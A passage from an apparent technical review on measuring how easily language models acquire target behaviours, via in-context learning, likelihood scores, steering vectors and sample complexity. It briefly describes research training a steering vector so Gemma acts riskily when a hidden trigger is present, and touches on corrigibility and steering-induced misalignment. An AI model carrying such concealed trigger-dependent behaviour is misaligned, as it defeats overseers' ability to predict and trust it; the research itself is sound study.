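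In real models, evidence accumulates more slowly than this. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the log posterior odds after N examples as b + γN^(1−α). Here b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α discounts later examples. The odds are even when

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With b = −20, γ = 2 and an illustrative α of 0.25, N* is about 22 instead of 10. A target that starts 40 bits behind needs about 54 examples, so doubling the deficit requires about two and a half times as many examples. The number of examples therefore ranks targets correctly if γ and α are the same for all of them, but it exaggerates the differences between hard targets.

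Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in the style of five personas, such as a believer in moral nihilism. They also varied the strength of a steering vector and left some strengths out when fitting the constants. At those strengths, predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and observed values of N* at 0.97. The fit is impressive, but they chose behaviours that they expected the model to learn almost perfectly within 128 examples. They also fitted the constants to the model's observed behaviour, so the formula does not predict in advance which behaviours will be easy to learn. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) proposes that b comes from a rule's complexity, with more complex rules having lower prior log-odds.

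### How far the Bayesian account holds

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the learning curve that a Bayesian learner should follow. In its simplest form, the expected probability of the next correct example after n examples is

[ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

P₊ is the probability of an example under the rule that produced it, P₋ is its probability under the alternatives, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors. K lets an example count for more or less than one update. Each example adds K log₂(P₊/P₋) bits, so P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.2 and K = 1 give the 2 bits used above.

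The Bayesian law did well on small models that Arora and colleagues trained on text drawn equally from five hidden Markov models. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the mix of training text. When the researchers fitted each law to the first 5 percent of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had a normalised error of 0.049 and the next best, a power law, had 0.062. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian law and three others had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference is compatible with how these models behave, but they do not claim to have proved that the models use it.

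Evidence from inside the models is more favourable. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six open models with sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered the correct posterior over the process's unseen states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers altered the part of the hidden state that the probe had identified, predictions stayed about as good as the untouched model's, whereas control interventions made them much worse. This is a better result than the failed intervention on OLMo-2-1B described earlier, though the researchers chose the 40 processes for their non-trivial belief structure.

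The main evidence against the account concerns the martingale property. Suppose a model has read 20 examples, whose order carries no information, and gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent. If it then generates more examples and adds them to its prompt, the probability will rise in some runs and fall in others. For a Bayesian learner, the average across runs must stay at 70 percent, because examples it generated itself contain no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this property in three experiments. They also found that uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires, and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

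*Position* (2026), a paper on Bayesian methods for systems of AI agents, offers a different explanation for the conflict. It suggests that mixed pretraining data and prompt design can both cause departures from Bayesian behavior, so a model may be Bayesian in some settings and not in others. An exact test needs a known prior, which nobody can write down for a model trained on web text. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) obtains a known prior by specifying the data source completely, then calculates the correct prediction after every token and compares it with a transformer's loss.

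To rank targets, a trainer only needs less plausible rules to reliably take more examples, even if the model's inference isn't exactly Bayesian. But if the inference isn't exact, a figure such as "20 bits behind" is a constant fitted to a curve and shouldn't be read as the probability the model assigns to a rule.

### Three ways to take the measurement

In-context learnability can mean any of these:

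- Performance at k examples is the share of new questions that the model answers as the target requires after k examples in the prompt.
- The smallest sufficient k is the number of examples at which that share first reaches a threshold, such as 90 percent.
- Output likelihood is the average log-probability that the unmodified model gives to each token of the target's answers, with no examples in the prompt. Perplexity, the exponential of the negative of this average, is the same measure on another scale.

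Performance at a fixed k takes the least computation to measure but is the easiest to misread. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, learning curves are S-shaped, changing little at first and then rising suddenly. At 8 examples, a model can therefore do equally badly on a target it would pick up at 20 examples and one it would pick up at 500. The smallest sufficient k distinguishes the two, but finding it requires testing many prompt lengths and choosing a threshold. Fitting the whole curve requires no threshold, but works only if the curve rises far enough to fit.

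Output likelihood gives a graded score even for a behaviour that the model never produces on its own. Its weakness is that most of the probability depends on wording. An awkwardly phrased cautious answer scores worse than a fluent one, whatever rule it illustrates. One remedy is to write a cautious and an ordinary answer to every question and calculate

d(x) = log₂ p(cautious answer | x) − log₂ p(ordinary answer | x)

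The score for B is then the average of d on medical questions minus its average on the rest. For C, it is the average on questions with an even number of words minus the average on those with an odd number. If d averages −2 on medical questions and −12 elsewhere, B scores 10 bits, even though the model gives the ordinary answer a higher probability in both groups. If medical questions are spread equally over even and odd lengths, C would probably score close to zero. A's score is the plain average of d, so quirks of wording don't cancel, and it is not comparable with the other two.

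### Choosing training data by its likelihood

Of the three measures, output likelihood has the most direct evidence linking it to fine-tuning. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) kept a set of instructions fixed and varied the responses. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each instruction, calculates the probability of each under the base model, and fine-tunes as usual on the most probable one. The conference abstract specifies a normalised probability, presumably so that short responses have no automatic advantage.

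Their first experiment used about 80,800 instructions in coding, mathematics and logic. Six larger models supplied roughly ten extra responses per instruction, which the researchers filtered by final answer. After fine-tuning on the GRAPE selection, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 percent over nine benchmark scores. It averaged 36.8 percent after training on the original data and 38.8 percent after training on responses from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the pool. After training on three times as many responses, chosen at random, it averaged 31.7 percent. Across four base models, GRAPE led these alternatives by 2.7 to 17.3 points.

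The second experiment isolates likelihood better. Zhang, Dai and Peng took 350,400 instructions from two public training collections and chose one existing response to each, which was the most probable, a random one or the least probable. The average benchmark scores were:

| Base model | Most probable | Random | Least probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.9 | 28.1 | 25.5 |
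| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.6 | 46.1 | 42.6 |

The results table labels the last group "Highest", but the paper's list of baselines indicates that this group contains the lowest-probability responses. The order is the same for all three models. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the most probable responses also scored higher than training on all 1.58 million available examples, which scored 33.2.

However, a high likelihood is not always better. When the researchers trained base models on solutions from fine-tuned copies of themselves, the average fell from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral-7B and from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute this to a loss of diversity.

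GRAPE's results concern data more than targets. All responses to an instruction aim at a good answer, so the experiments show that some ways of writing the answers teach the same target better than others. A trainer choosing between B and C needs to know whether a target is easier to instill when its outputs are more likely. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) comes somewhat closer to answering this by comparing whole data sets. In many tasks and models, data with lower perplexity under the base model led to better results after fine-tuning. Perplexity predicted those results better than the length of the texts or their similarity in meaning to the benchmark did.

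Familiarity with the content seems to have a similar effect. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), accuracy peaked at 240 training examples. With 1,920 examples, accuracy depended strongly on how well the base model already knew the facts in them.

Perplexity is still a crude predictor. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts fine-tuning results, uses it as one feature among several. According to the paper, high-perplexity data slow convergence overall but often make loss fall more steeply at the start. A short trial run could therefore make an unnatural target look easy. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compared variants of a 1-billion-parameter model and found perplexity insufficient for predicting their performance after fine-tuning. The paper's new proxies cut the prediction error by more than half.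 Its negative result applies only partly to naturalness, because the study compares models on fixed tasks, while a measure of naturalness has to compare targets for a fixed model.

### Whether prompting and fine-tuning find the same targets easy

Bayesian theory gives a reason to expect that targets a model picks up easily from a prompt are also easy to fine-tune into it. If fine-tuning on examples of T raises the prior on T until the model needs no prompt, then a target that starts 20 bits behind has to make up the same 20 bits through prompting or fine-tuning. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) places in-context learning, supervised fine-tuning and a form of reinforcement learning in one Bayesian framework, though its proof that a pretrained transformer matches the ideal Bayesian predictor assumes unlimited capacity and data. Arora and colleagues saw something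 like this change in the prior in their small models. A little fine-tuning on one of the five hidden Markov models shifted the fitted prior sharply towards it and left the model's knowledge of each process largely intact, but more fine-tuning changed that knowledge too.

Direct comparisons show less agreement. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One data set described fictional celebrities, such as a woman named Daphne Barrington who directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities under test, the name always came before the description. The model then had to choose the right name from four options, given only the description. With the data set in its prompt, it was almost always right. After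 fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, although guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, because it tended to choose names that had followed a description in training.

The gap was smaller on other data:

- On 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting was still better at reversing the comparison, but by less.
- On 69 syllogisms, fine-tuning led to some correct inferences and prompting to many more.
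- On a web of facts about 110 categories with invented names, prompting was moderately better. Fine-tuning alone now produced some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts gave the model another route to the answer.
- On categories for which the data stated only the parent category, both methods did poorly.

Lampinen and colleagues closed most of the gap by asking a model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training data, then adding them to the fine-tuning set. This shows that the fine-tuned weights could hold the facts in both directions. The original sentences also fitted a narrower rule, "complete these sentences in this order", and the model had learned that rule during fine-tuning. A good score from prompting would have wrongly predicted that fine-tuning on the one-way data would succeed, but correctly predicted success with the expanded data. The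 study tested only one model, mostly on facts about nonsense words, so it is uncertain whether the result applies to behaviours such as caution.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, by contrast found that fine-tuning did better than prompting on a different kind of task. They taught 18 open models artificial languages using strings generated from invented grammars. To compare the two methods fairly, they used AUROC to measure how reliably a model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen. The two methods performed equally well on related languages with altered grammars, and both succeeded only on the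 closest one.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the same strings are difficult for a model after fine-tuning and after prompting. For each model, they correlated the two losses on identical test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The same strings thus tend to be difficult under both methods at first, but the results diverge as the model learns the language better. This is a problem for trainers, who need the fine-tuned model to have the target at the end of training.

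Llama-3.1-8B was among the worst models at learning the language from a prompt, yet fine-tuning taught it the language almost perfectly. This suggests that a model's failure to learn a target from a prompt is weak evidence that the target is hard to train. Success is better evidence that the model is capable of the behaviour, but the celebrity experiment shows that fine-tuning on the same examples may still teach something else.

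None of these comparisons ranks many different targets by both methods. Ghosh and colleagues' correlation is between strings of the same language, and their six languages use only two grammars. To validate the measure, someone would have to record the smallest sufficient k for perhaps a hundred targets, fine-tune on matched data for each, and correlate k with fidelity.

### What else affects the score

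A long prompt can fail because of its length. If each question and answer takes 300 tokens, 128 examples fill 38,400 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues compared models at no more than 32 examples because all of them could fit that many. Lampinen and colleagues used only an eighth of the documents from their largest data sets because they found that long contexts caused interference. Arora and colleagues discarded results from the last tenth of the context window, where many models got worse. An experimenter can control for length by teaching an easy rule with equally long prompts and checking that the model still follows it.

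Order and wording also affect the result. Xie and colleagues' synthetic networks were sensitive to the order of the examples, and sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. A model may also copy the most recent answers instead of inferring a rule. *Belief or Circuitry?* tests this possibility. If the last five answers in a prompt are cautious, copying them looks like learning A. Averaging over many random orders reduces the problem, and Arora and colleagues used 50 prompts for each model and data set.

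The effect of wording is harder to remove by averaging. Ghosh and colleagues found that in-context performance varied more when they kept a grammar and changed only the symbols of its alphabet than when they changed the grammar itself. Performance was worst with tokens that the model had rarely seen in pretraining. Changing the symbols affected fine-tuning much less. A low in-context score may therefore reflect unfamiliar words in the examples rather than an unfamiliar rule.

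Refusals complicate the test for chat models. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that instruction tuning lowered the prior of unwanted behaviours but not the model's ability to learn them from examples. A low score at small k may therefore reflect training against a behaviour and be weak evidence of whether the model can produce it. Refusals can also raise the score when the target is caution. A chat model that declines every medical question might seem to follow B, although it never gives the careful answer that B requires. Graders should count refusals separately, and trainers should run the test on the exact model they intend to fine-tune.

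The largest complication is that a prompt can either describe a target or show examples of it. "Answer cautiously if the question has an even number of words" identifies C in one sentence. In the Bayesian picture, this description supplies at once all the evidence that examples would have to build up, so the model only has to carry out the rule. With examples, the model also has to find the rule. Fine-tuning on questions and answers requires this too, so a trainer who plans to use such data should put examples in the prompt, without a description. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) claims in its subtitle that an instruction is worth 100 examples in fine-tuning. If that holds for behaviours like these, a trainer who can include instructions in the training data has an easier task.

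### Scoring the three targets

To compare A, B and C fairly, an experimenter would use the same questions for all three, so that only the answers differ between prompts. Medical and other questions would each be split equally between even and odd word counts. A grader would then check the model's answers to new questions on which the targets disagree.

Suppose that, whichever rule applies, 98 percent of answers follow it. Medical examples fit A and B equally well, so only examples from other subjects can distinguish them. An ordinary answer to a question about mending a bicycle has a probability of 0.98 under B and 0.02 under A, which gives log₂ 49, or 5.6 bits, of evidence for B. Two such answers outweigh prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for A. B should therefore need only a few well-chosen examples, provided that the model already groups questions by subject.

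A serious rival to C is the random rule "be cautious at random, half the time". Each example has a probability of 0.98 under C and 0.5 under the random rule, so it adds about 1 bit of evidence for C over the random rule. In a balanced prompt, each example adds the same amount for B. If B starts 5 bits behind the random rule and C starts 20 bits behind, B reaches even odds with it after 6 examples and C after 21.

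That estimate favors C because it assumes that the model can check every example against the rule. To do this, the model must count the words in each question correctly, and a miscount turns evidence for C into evidence against it. If the model miscounts half the time, γ in Bigelow and colleagues' formula is zero and no number of examples is enough. The same model may still follow a written description of C if it can write out its count before answering. C would then look natural if the prompt describes the rule, but not if the prompt only gives examples.

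## The view that a target is natural if one direction in the activations produces it

A model can fail to follow a target from a prompt because the prompt is too long or its words are unfamiliar. Steering avoids both problems by adding a fixed vector directly to the model's hidden states while it runs. The experimenter then observes how the model's behaviour changes. If one vector is enough to make the model answer cautiously, the model must already have everything else that cautious answers require.

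Steering is a stricter test than probing, which can find concepts that the model doesn't use. Adding a vector to the activations changes the model's answers only if later layers respond to it.

Fine-tuning may often amount to steering. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently between a risky and a safe option, without labelling either option. The trained model could then identify itself as risky or safe. They used a rank-64 adapter in a single layer and recorded what it added at 40 tokens, half of them from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along one line. They used the model's output layer to convert the direction for safe behaviour into words, and the top ten included "cautious" and "cautions". A single vector trained from scratch did at least as well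 as the adapters on every task except one with a hidden trigger.

If fine-tuning mostly finds one useful direction, a trainer can learn a lot by looking for that direction first. But Wang and colleagues chose tasks already known for surprising generalisation, so ordinary fine-tuning may be less simple.

### How to make a steering vector

The usual recipe takes the difference between two averages. To make a vector for caution, an experimenter would proceed as follows:

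1. Collect 250 questions, each with a cautious answer and an ordinary one.
2. Run both versions through the frozen model and save the hidden state at the last token, after one chosen layer. Call these hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ for question i.
3. Average the differences: s = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).
4. On new questions, replace the hidden state h at that layer with h + λs, where λ sets the strength.

Averaging removes what is specific to each question and keeps what the cautious answers share, along with anything else that consistently separates the two groups. One of the pairs for formality in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about it. If every pair were like this one, the vector could just as well represent the difference between emails and text messages.

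An experimenter can also find the vector, v, by gradient descent. The model stays frozen, and only v, which is added at one layer, is trained with the usual fine-tuning loss. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, v has one-sixteenth as many trainable numbers as a rank-8 adapter on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a third method, which averages the differences between a fine-tuned model's hidden states and the base model's on the same prompts. This method can't be used for forecasting because it needs the finished fine-tuning run.

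### Measuring efficacy

A strong enough push in any direction changes a model's behaviour, usually by damaging it. A fair score therefore has to fix the side effect, meaning the change on unrelated text. Let b(v) be the rate of the target behaviour when the experimenter adds v, and let KL(v) be the average KL divergence from the unmodified model's next-token predictions on unrelated text. Then:

efficacy = b(λv) − average of b(μr) over random directions r, with λ and μ set so that KL(λv) = KL(μr) = κ

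Here κ is the permitted side effect, such as 0.05 bits per token. Suppose the unmodified model is cautious on 10 percent of questions. If the caution vector raises this to 70 percent and random vectors with the same side effect raise it to 14 percent, the efficacy is the difference, 56 points. The comparison with random vectors is needed because a disrupted model may hedge or refuse more often, and a grader could mistake this for caution.

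The score has a ceiling. A model that is already cautious on 95 percent of medical questions can gain only 5 percentage points, even though caution clearly comes naturally to it. Measuring the change in log-odds reduces this problem, as does reporting the starting rate beside the score.

Published experiments seldom follow this definition exactly. The main reliability studies use a fixed range of strengths and measure only the change in behaviour.

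### How reliably steering works

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) applied the averaging recipe to 40 data sets, most of them about a persona or attitude. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat chose between two answers to each question. The researchers measured the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other (a logit is a log-probability before normalisation) at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. They then fitted a line to this difference as a function of strength and called its slope steerability.

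Steerability varied widely between behaviours and between questions about the same behaviour. For several data sets, the vector made the target answer less likely on almost half the questions, which is about what an unrelated vector should do. A vector can produce an average gain even if it works on little more than half the inputs, so a trainer should look at both the average and the share of inputs where the target answer becomes less likely.

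Some of the variation came from the answer format. The training data paired each option letter with the target answer equally often, yet many vectors worked much better when the target answer had a particular letter, or was "Yes" instead of "No". The favoured letter differed between data sets. These biases explained much of the variance for some behaviours and little for others.

One of the data sets with high median steerability concerned corrigibility, the standard example of an anti-natural goal. This is weak evidence against calling corrigibility anti-natural, because the model only had to choose a written answer that expressed a corrigible attitude, not defer to anyone's correction.

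Tan and colleagues also found that behaviours ranked similarly by steerability in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.769. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the data set. This result could support or undermine steerability as a measure of naturalness. Different models may have learned similar concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, in which case the same targets should be natural for them. Or some data sets may contain clearer questions, in which case the score reflects how the questions were written. Someone could distinguish these explanations by writing a second data set for each behaviour and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

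The vectors usually kept working when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steerability with and without the added instructions had a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. The vectors tended to transfer less well the more the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour, although this relationship was weak. This is still a concern for trainers, who usually want behaviour that the model doesn't yet show.

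### Geometry that predicts reliability

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why steering works better for some behaviours than for others. The study extends a short paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 data sets from the same collection, making a vector for each behaviour from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours. For the six most steerable behaviours, steering raised the logit difference by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, depending on the style of the training prompts, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 8 to 23.

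Two properties of the hidden states predicted these results. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ and their mean, s. A cosine of 1 means a difference points the same way as s, and 0 means it is at right angles to s. Where agreement was higher, the average effect was larger and fewer questions showed an effect in the wrong direction.

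When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and their mean vector s is short. If they all have the same length ℓ, the length of s is ℓ times their average cosine with s. A typical difference was about twice as long as s in the most steerable data sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. With equal lengths, the average cosines would be about 0.5 in the most steerable data sets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable.

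This cancellation shortens the vector for behaviours with poor agreement, and because Braun used λ = 1 for most tests, a shorter vector meant a weaker push. Some of the link between agreement and effect size is therefore built into the method. The link between agreement and wrong-way steering is better evidence, because shortening a vector shouldn't change which way it pushes.

The other predictor is how well the positive and negative hidden states separate along s. Braun projected them onto the line through the two group means and calculated

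d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(v⁺ + v⁻))

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the means of the projected groups and v⁺ and v⁻ their variances. For two bell curves of equal width, a cut halfway between the means puts 31 percent of points on the wrong side when d′ is 1, and 2 percent when it is 4. Higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer wrong-way pushes. The two predictors also correlated with each other, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

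Both measures can be calculated before fine-tuning with only a few hundred passes through the frozen model. For most behaviours, 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and one layer of a model released in 2023. Braun also points out that the correlations don't establish causation, and that agreement, separation and steerability may all follow from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour.

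### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with other methods on long, free-form answers. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tried to make the model include each one in its answers to ordinary instructions. An LLM judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

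| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| Low-rank edit of the hidden states (LoReFT) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| One direction, trained to detect and produce the concept (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| One vector, trained only to produce the concept | 0.026 |

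For the prompt, an LLM wrote an instruction to mention the concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a later paper on training steering vectors, gives an example in which an instruction to include references to programming constructs comes before the question "How can I make a cake?" The paper still uses prompting as a baseline.

Steering did worse than the prompts and fine-tuned models, even though it had the small advantage of a strength that could be tuned. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each vector, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers, increasing the strength beyond a certain point also made the concept less evident.

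A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break hidden states into many separate features. Its low ranking in the table is disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, and tests them on Gemma-2-9B using AxBench's ratings. Wu and colleagues themselves attribute part of the low ranking to poor feature labels.

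A method that controls a model weakly could still rank targets well, but scores this close to zero make it hard to distinguish a hard target from a very hard one. Averages over 500 concepts also can't show whether the concepts that work well for steering are the ones that work well for fine-tuning.

The differences among steering methods are more informative about naturalness. At test time, ReFT-r1 and difference of means both add a fixed vector at a chosen strength, but ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high on the same concepts. A low score for one vector may therefore mean that a better vector exists. The result in the last row conflicts with Wang and colleagues' success at training vectors from scratch. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap, as may the fact that Wu and colleagues trained their vector at one strength and then rescaled it for the test.

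A target also has no single correct vector. Braun trained vectors with seven styles of prompt. Cosine similarities between the vectors were as low as 0.07, but they worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. Wang and colleagues retrained a vector with new random seeds and also got noticeably different directions. Experimenters should therefore compare targets by the best effect they can obtain, not by whether repeated attempts find the same vector.

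### The objection about conditional targets

Steering with a constant vector adds the same vector for every input, so it seems suited to producing A, caution on all questions, and unable to produce B or C. If so, a target's steering score would depend partly on whether the target has a condition, no matter how easy that condition is to learn.

In the simplest case, however, adding a constant vector can produce B. In the earlier example, d, the log-odds of a cautious answer in bits, averages −2 on medical questions and −12 on others. A vector that adds 7 bits everywhere raises the averages to +5 and −5, so the model tends to answer cautiously on medical questions and ordinarily on the rest, as B requires. At 15 bits, the same vector makes both averages positive and produces A. Steering can thus produce a conditional target when the model already favors the behavior more where the condition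 holds, but only within a range of strengths. The experimenter has to check non-medical questions to find that range.

The same vector can't produce C. If medical questions are spread equally over even and odd lengths, d averages −7 for both. Any constant shift changes both averages by the same amount, and at 7 bits the model still follows B regardless of word count.

The averaging recipe can fail on B for a different reason. Suppose the experimenter contrasts answers that obey B with answers that break it. The difference is cautious minus ordinary on medical questions, and ordinary minus cautious on the others. If caution has the same direction c in both cases, the differences are c and −c, and with equal numbers of questions they average to zero. Directional agreement would be very poor, and B would look unsteerable even in a model that represents both caution and medicine perfectly. A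 better method is to make the vector from caution alone and include the condition in the test.

Later layers can also turn a constant vector v into conditional behaviour. In attention, the model takes the dot product of a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token, and a larger product gives that earlier token more influence. If W is the matrix that produces queries, adding v to the hidden state changes the product for token j by (Wv)·kⱼ, ignoring normalisation. This change depends on the key kⱼ, so the same v can make the model attend to a particular word when the prompt contains it and have little effect otherwise.

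For example, Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones when it was absent, adding the vector only at the last token before the answer. Accuracy was close to 100 percent on new examples of the same kind. When they replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those of the unsteered model, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary, but it fits the explanation that attention makes the behavior depend on the trigger.

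The success was narrow. In a further test, the steered model was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger. An adapter failed this test too, so the failure doesn't show that a vector is weaker than LoRA. A trigger in the prompt is also an easier condition than a subject. For B, attention would have to respond to dozens of medical words, which is plausible if their keys have something in common. For C, no single word is enough to determine whether the total is even, so attention could help only if an earlier layer had already computed the answer and stored it at some token.

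The reply therefore weakens the objection for B but doesn't remove it. An adapter can add more of a direction on some inputs than on others, or reverse its sign, and Wang and colleagues' finding that the additions lay along one line is consistent with both. A constant vector can produce conditional behavior only through conditions that the model already computes, so a test based on one will tend to underrate a conditional target that an adapter could learn with a little more data.

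### What a failure to steer means

It makes sense to attribute unreliable steering to the model's representation of a behaviour only after trying several methods of finding the direction, several layers and several strengths. Braun argues that the representation is the main cause because changing the style of the training prompts didn't fix the problem. But all seven styles used the difference of means, and AxBench shows how much a different method can improve steering. The layer or strength may also be wrong.

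A model may have the target in a form that one vector can't produce. Tan and colleagues suggest that what an experimenter treats as one behaviour may be several in the model. For example, caution could consist of admitting uncertainty, recommending a doctor and declining to answer, each with its own direction. The average of these directions might produce none of the three behaviours well, while three separate vectors could work.

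The representation may also be non-linear. Braun cites experiments on recurrent networks in which different distances along a direction represented different classes rather than different amounts of the same thing. Adding a fixed amount would then move some inputs into the right class and others past it. Braun also found that linear classifiers could separate the two groups of hidden states with little or no overlap even for behaviours that steered badly, so poor steering doesn't mean the information is missing.

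A more flexible edit can test these possibilities. For example, the experimenter can replace h with Wh + b, where W is a matrix fitted to the data, so that the change depends on the input. If this works where every constant vector failed, the model may already have had usable material for the target. But a full matrix has millions of entries, so, like a large probe, the edit could instead have learned the target from its examples.

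## The view that a target is natural if little training is needed

The more freely an experimenter can edit a model's hidden states, the more the experiment resembles fine-tuning. One could therefore fine-tune the model on the target and measure how much training it needs. On this view, a target is natural if the model learns it from few examples or with a small change to its weights.

Training uses examples and computing time, so the quantity trainers care about is how much training a target needs, and the other measures are substitutes for it. A probe can test whether a model recognises medical questions, and a steering vector can test whether pushing the model's activations makes it cautious. To learn B, caution on medical questions only, the model has to connect the two, and the amount of training needed includes the training that makes this connection. The same argument applies to corrigibility,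 where the count would include the examples a model needs to learn both to recognise a correction and to defer to it.

### Counting examples

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, start from a curve that plots loss on new data against the number of training examples. Let L(n) be the loss after training on n examples, averaged over random draws of the examples. The sample complexity at tolerance ε is the point where the curve first reaches ε:

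n(ε) = min{n : L(n) ≤ ε}

If L is the error rate and ε is 0.05, this is the number of examples after which the model breaks the rule on at most 5 percent of new questions.

Their second measure, surplus description length, adds up the loss above the tolerance along the whole curve:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

When loss is measured in bits, SDL is the part of Voita and Titov's online codelength that comes from the learner's loss exceeding the tolerance. In the earlier example of two concepts and 1,000 labels, both probes reached a tolerance of 0.1 bits per label after training on 400 labels, so their sample complexity is the same to the nearest block. But the surplus is 90 + 40 + 40 = 170 bits for concept one and 90 + 80 + 120 = 290 bits for concept two, because the second probe had higher loss before reaching the tolerance. Unlike the full codelength, neither surplus would grow with more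 labels.

Whitney and colleagues designed these formulas to compare representations, but they can also be used to compare targets. For targets, the error rate is usually a better choice of L than log loss, which depends mostly on wording.

### Why the ranking can change with the amount of data

Two learning curves can cross, so the target that looks easier after 100 examples may look harder after 10,000. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with labels that give the parity of a hidden subset of d bits. One learner gets a copy of the correct label that is sometimes flipped at random, so it does fairly well from the first example but never improves. The other gets the raw bits and can do little until it has about d independent examples, when it can find the exact rule by solving a set of linear equations.

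The same thing happened on real data. Whitney and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from three representations of the images:

| Representation | Loss at 60 examples | Loss at 31,936 examples | Examples to reach a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from a network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Compressed code from a network trained on the digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

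The ranking of representations can depend on the size of the data set. One representation was best with 60 examples and worst with 31,936. In predicting parts of speech from ELMo, the lowest layer gave the shortest codelength with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838. Fixing the tolerance ε removes this dependence. If the data run out before the loss reaches ε, the method gives a lower bound instead of a premature ranking.

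The choice of tolerance can still change the ranking, as B and C (caution when the word count is even) show. Some questions are borderline for B, such as one about vitamins or a limping dog. If careful graders disagree about 3 percent of questions, no amount of training will reliably bring the error below about 3 percent. B probably needs far fewer examples than C at ε = 0.10, but at ε = 0.01 B's sample complexity is infinite. C has no borderline cases, so a model that learned to count words could meet the stricter tolerance. A trainer therefore has to choose a tolerance that suits the purpose and use it for every target.

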